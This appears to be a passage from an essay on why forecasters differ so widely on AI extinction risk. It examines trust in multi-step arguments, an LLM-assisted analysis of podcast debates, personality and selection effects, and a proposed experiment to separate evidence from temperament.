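### Trust in long arguments

The sceptics were also less willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. One said that theories usually fail in practice unless they have a firm mathematical basis. Another distrusted thought experiments after spending time on them at college. The worried participants replied that base rates are little help when a technology would change the world so much.

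A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected to calling this a difference in worldview. People worried about AI may trust long arguments on every subject, which would be a general habit of mind, good or bad. Or they may trust such arguments only about AI, perhaps making an exception for an idea they are attached to. The study covered only AI, so it can't show which explanation is right.

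Another reader suggested that the difference comes from the burden of proof. Nobody has ever built an AI able to wipe out humanity, so a sceptic can simply point to the historical record. Anyone who predicts a break with that record has to explain, in several steps, why the future will be different. On this view, the same person would switch styles if she had to defend the other side.

A third commenter accepted this but thought it didn't help the worried side. They said long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, so a forecaster who wants to be right should usually avoid positions that need them. That is a fair warning, but the sceptics' case has hidden steps too. Getting from "this has never happened" to "it won't happen by 2100" requires assuming that AI resembles earlier technologies and that people will notice and fix problems in time.

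*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) suggests that pessimistic and optimistic arguments about AI differ little in length. The researchers used several language models to extract conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated ones, from what guests on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* had said about AI. The version revised in September 2026 covers 1,943 conclusions. Pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. The difference is statistically significant but too small to suggest that the two sides think in different ways.

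The main aim was to find what the two sides disagree about. The models compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments in pairs and looked for *root* disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all the others. For existential risk, the pairs divided as follows:

| Kind of claim | Share of the premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
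| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The remaining few percent concerned definitions. In one pair, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that people's own AI assistants would block harmful AI systems, as spam filters block junk mail, and that countermeasures have always followed new technology. Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled permanently, argued that there is no second attempt after an existential disaster. Both thought extinction unacceptable. Koçak and colleagues say the whole debate mainly divides people who think AI is designed and its makers can control it from people who think its behaviour emerges in ways nobody can foresee.

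This makes a clash of values an unlikely cause of the spread, but it doesn't rule out temperament. An optimist might find it obvious that countermeasures will appear in time, and the analysis would record her optimism as a belief about cause and effect. Koçak and colleagues say they make no claim about why people hold their views, and podcast guests may give reasons that have little to do with how they reached their conclusions.

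### Whose change of mind would count

Participants in the adversarial collaboration expected to learn a lot from whether people like themselves changed their minds. For the median sceptic, the most informative question was whether top superforecasters would become more worried. She expected to gain 1.15% as much from the answer as from knowing the outcome for certain. The figure for the worried group was 0.43%.

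The worried group cared more about the views of five AI alignment researchers. If at least three of the five had halved their estimates of the danger by the time 2030 arrived, most worried participants would become much less worried. The question was worth 2.43% of the maximum to the worried group and nothing to the median sceptic. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change their forecasts at all. One reasoned that if these researchers couldn't convince him now, he shouldn't be convinced by them changing their minds later.

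Learning the answer to the question would probably widen the gap between worried and sceptical participants. In a typical pair, a worried participant at 30% would drop to 15% if the researchers changed their minds and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. She thought they were four times as likely not to change their minds. Her sceptical partner's forecast would stay the same in either case.

This could be simple conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants saw a peer's change of mind as a sign that new evidence had appeared. The numbers fit both explanations, and the researchers left distinguishing them to future work.

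Even if forecasters disagree because they have different evidence, sharing it won't narrow the spread as much as that explanation implies. People judge much of what they hear by who said it. When each side thinks the other reasons badly, it may give little weight to a fact that comes with the other side's interpretation.

### Personality tests

The participants in the adversarial collaboration took no personality test, but the organisers noticed that the sceptics spent more time on each question, met more deadlines and were very communicative by email, which suggested that the sceptics might be more conscientious. Early reviewers guessed that the worried group might score higher on openness to experience, a trait that includes curiosity about unconventional ideas.

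The way the sceptics were selected is a simpler explanation for their punctuality. Nine of the eleven were superforecasters, whose reputations come from completing forecasting tasks carefully, and all eleven had already stuck with the XPT for months. People who had missed deadlines would have been less likely to be invited.

A commenter on the XPT announcement proposed testing openness and *neuroticism*, a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions. He argued that experts who sign up to debate existential risk with strangers are probably unusually open, and that neurotic people may start by assuming the world is dangerous.

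Surveys of the public provide some support for his claim about neuroticism. *P(doom) versus AI optimism* found that Americans who were more agreeable, less neurotic and less lonely tended to be more optimistic about AI. Participants answered in June 2023, and the study measured personality with a questionnaire of only ten items, according to PsyPost.

A Japanese survey, *GAAIS-J*, found the same for neuroticism but the opposite for openness. More open people had more positive attitudes to generative AI (a correlation of 0.30) and fewer negative ones (−0.19). Conscientious people also had fewer negative attitudes (−0.23), which fits the organisers' impression of the sceptics. These attitudes aren't forecasts of extinction, though, and an open person could enjoy the technology while fearing where it leads.

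The correlations are also small. Neuroticism had a correlation of 0.14 with negative attitudes and accounted for about 2% of the variation. Suppose the same correlation held for the logarithm of people's extinction forecasts, and one standard deviation of those forecasts was a factor of ten. The forecasts of two people two standard deviations apart in neuroticism would then differ by a factor of 1.9 on average. Short questionnaires measure personality imprecisely, so the true effect could be larger, but it would have to be many times larger to explain a hundredfold gap.

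Broad beliefs may contribute more to the spread than personality does. In *End of world beliefs are common*, Billet and colleagues asked Americans when and how they thought the world would end. About a third of the 1,409 people surveyed expected it within their lifetime, according to the UCI School of Social Ecology. Beliefs about the end, including who controls it and what comes after, were linked to how people saw climate change, pandemics, nuclear conflict and new technology. The XPT participant who left extinction up to God held a belief of this kind. Like temperament, such a belief shifts a person's forecasts on every risk, but people can learn it from a church and lose it if they leave.

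### Who enters the field, and what they stand to gain

Experts may be more worried about AI than other people are because worried people are more likely to become experts. Suppose one in ten graduates thinks AI is very dangerous, and those who do are nine times as likely as the others to go into research on its risks. Half of the researchers in that field will then think so, even if nobody changes their mind after joining. An outsider might wrongly conclude that studying the risks had made them worried.

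A study's choice of experts matters as much as the experts' choice of career. The XPT's experts were far more likely than its superforecasters to have attended an effective altruism meetup. A University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in general found little concern about an existential threat, according to Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Knowing a lot about AI evidently doesn't make everyone fear extinction, although people who avoid the subject of extinction may also be more likely to choose ordinary AI research.

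Friends and colleagues can then reinforce the difference. People who work on AI risk hear the best arguments for it every week, while a superforecaster hears more often about predictions that failed. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics objected that effective altruism had too much influence on the AI debate. Katja Grace, whose organisation AI Impacts surveys AI researchers, replied that she had also written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct. Her example shows that someone can belong to a community and still know the case against its views.

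Both sides also have something to gain from their estimates. A commenter on the adversarial collaboration argued that if the worried people are right, they are among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. This understates the pressure to give low estimates. Superforecasters have reputations for staying calm when others panic, and AI researchers who decide their work may kill everyone would have to think about resigning. Kestin and Soares also note that career choice could bias AI researchers towards low estimates.

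Self-interest doesn't explain everything the participants did. Six of the eleven worried participants lowered their forecasts during the collaboration, and none raised them. People trying to make their cause look as urgent as possible would not have lowered their forecasts.

### Why a disposition may still be right

A forecast driven by temperament can still be reasonable, because a habit can reflect evidence the forecaster no longer remembers. Suppose a forecaster has heard 200 alarming predictions in her career and only one came true. If she now gives every new alarm about a 0.5% chance before hearing the details, she is using a sound estimate of how often alarms are right, even if she looks stubborn. The success of the no-change rule on the XPT's resolved questions shows how well that kind of caution can work.

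Such a habit is useful only to the extent that the new question resembles the ones it was learned from. A forecaster who learned caution from elections and commodity prices has evidence about those subjects, which may not apply to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did, and caution about dramatic change may be why. Worried people can also defend their disposition as based on evidence, if they learned it by watching AI repeatedly do what experts had said it couldn't.

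The origin of a belief also can't show that it is false. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is right whenever the room is at 20 degrees, but someone who discovers that it is stuck should stop using it to judge the temperature. Similarly, if a sceptic would have said 0.12%, or a worried person 20%, whatever the evidence about AI had been, other people can learn nothing about the danger from that forecast.

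### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To separate the effects of evidence and temperament, researchers would need people who haven't yet formed a view on AI risk. They could recruit several hundred who know little about the subject, measure their personalities, and ask them to estimate how often rare events with known frequencies occur, such as deaths from lightning. Those answers would show who gives high estimates regardless of the subject. The participants would then forecast several unrelated risks, including AI.

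Next, the researchers would randomly assign people to spend the same number of hours studying the best case for worry, the best case against it, both, or an unrelated subject. Half of each group would know from the start that they would have to defend their forecasts to well-informed opponents. Everyone would also judge a set of old many-step arguments about technology. The researchers would already know the outcomes, and would disguise the names and dates.

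| What the researchers compare | If evidence drives the spread | If temperament does |
|---|---|---|
| People who studied both cases, before and after | Forecasts move closer together | The gap stays about the same |
| Forecasts on unrelated risks, after correcting for number habits | Little correlation | Strong correlation |
| Personality scores and final forecasts | Little connection | A clear connection |
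| Opposite reading lists | Large differences between the groups | Small differences between the groups |

The other parts of the design would test the remaining explanations. If people who expected to defend their forecasts gave less extreme answers about 2100, that would support Karger and colleagues' account of confirmation without feedback, although some people might moderate their answers only to avoid an argument. The disguised arguments would show whether people who trust long chains of reasoning in one subject also trust them in others, and whether those people are more or less accurate.

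The experiment would have to be far larger than the adversarial collaboration. With 22 people, a correlation between personality and forecasts has to reach about 0.42 to be statistically significant, three times the correlation for neuroticism in the Japanese survey. Researchers would need about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15.

The researchers would also have to stay in touch with the participants. To learn whether people were worried before they entered AI safety or became worried by working in it, the researchers would need to know which participants later took jobs in the field and what they had forecast beforehand.
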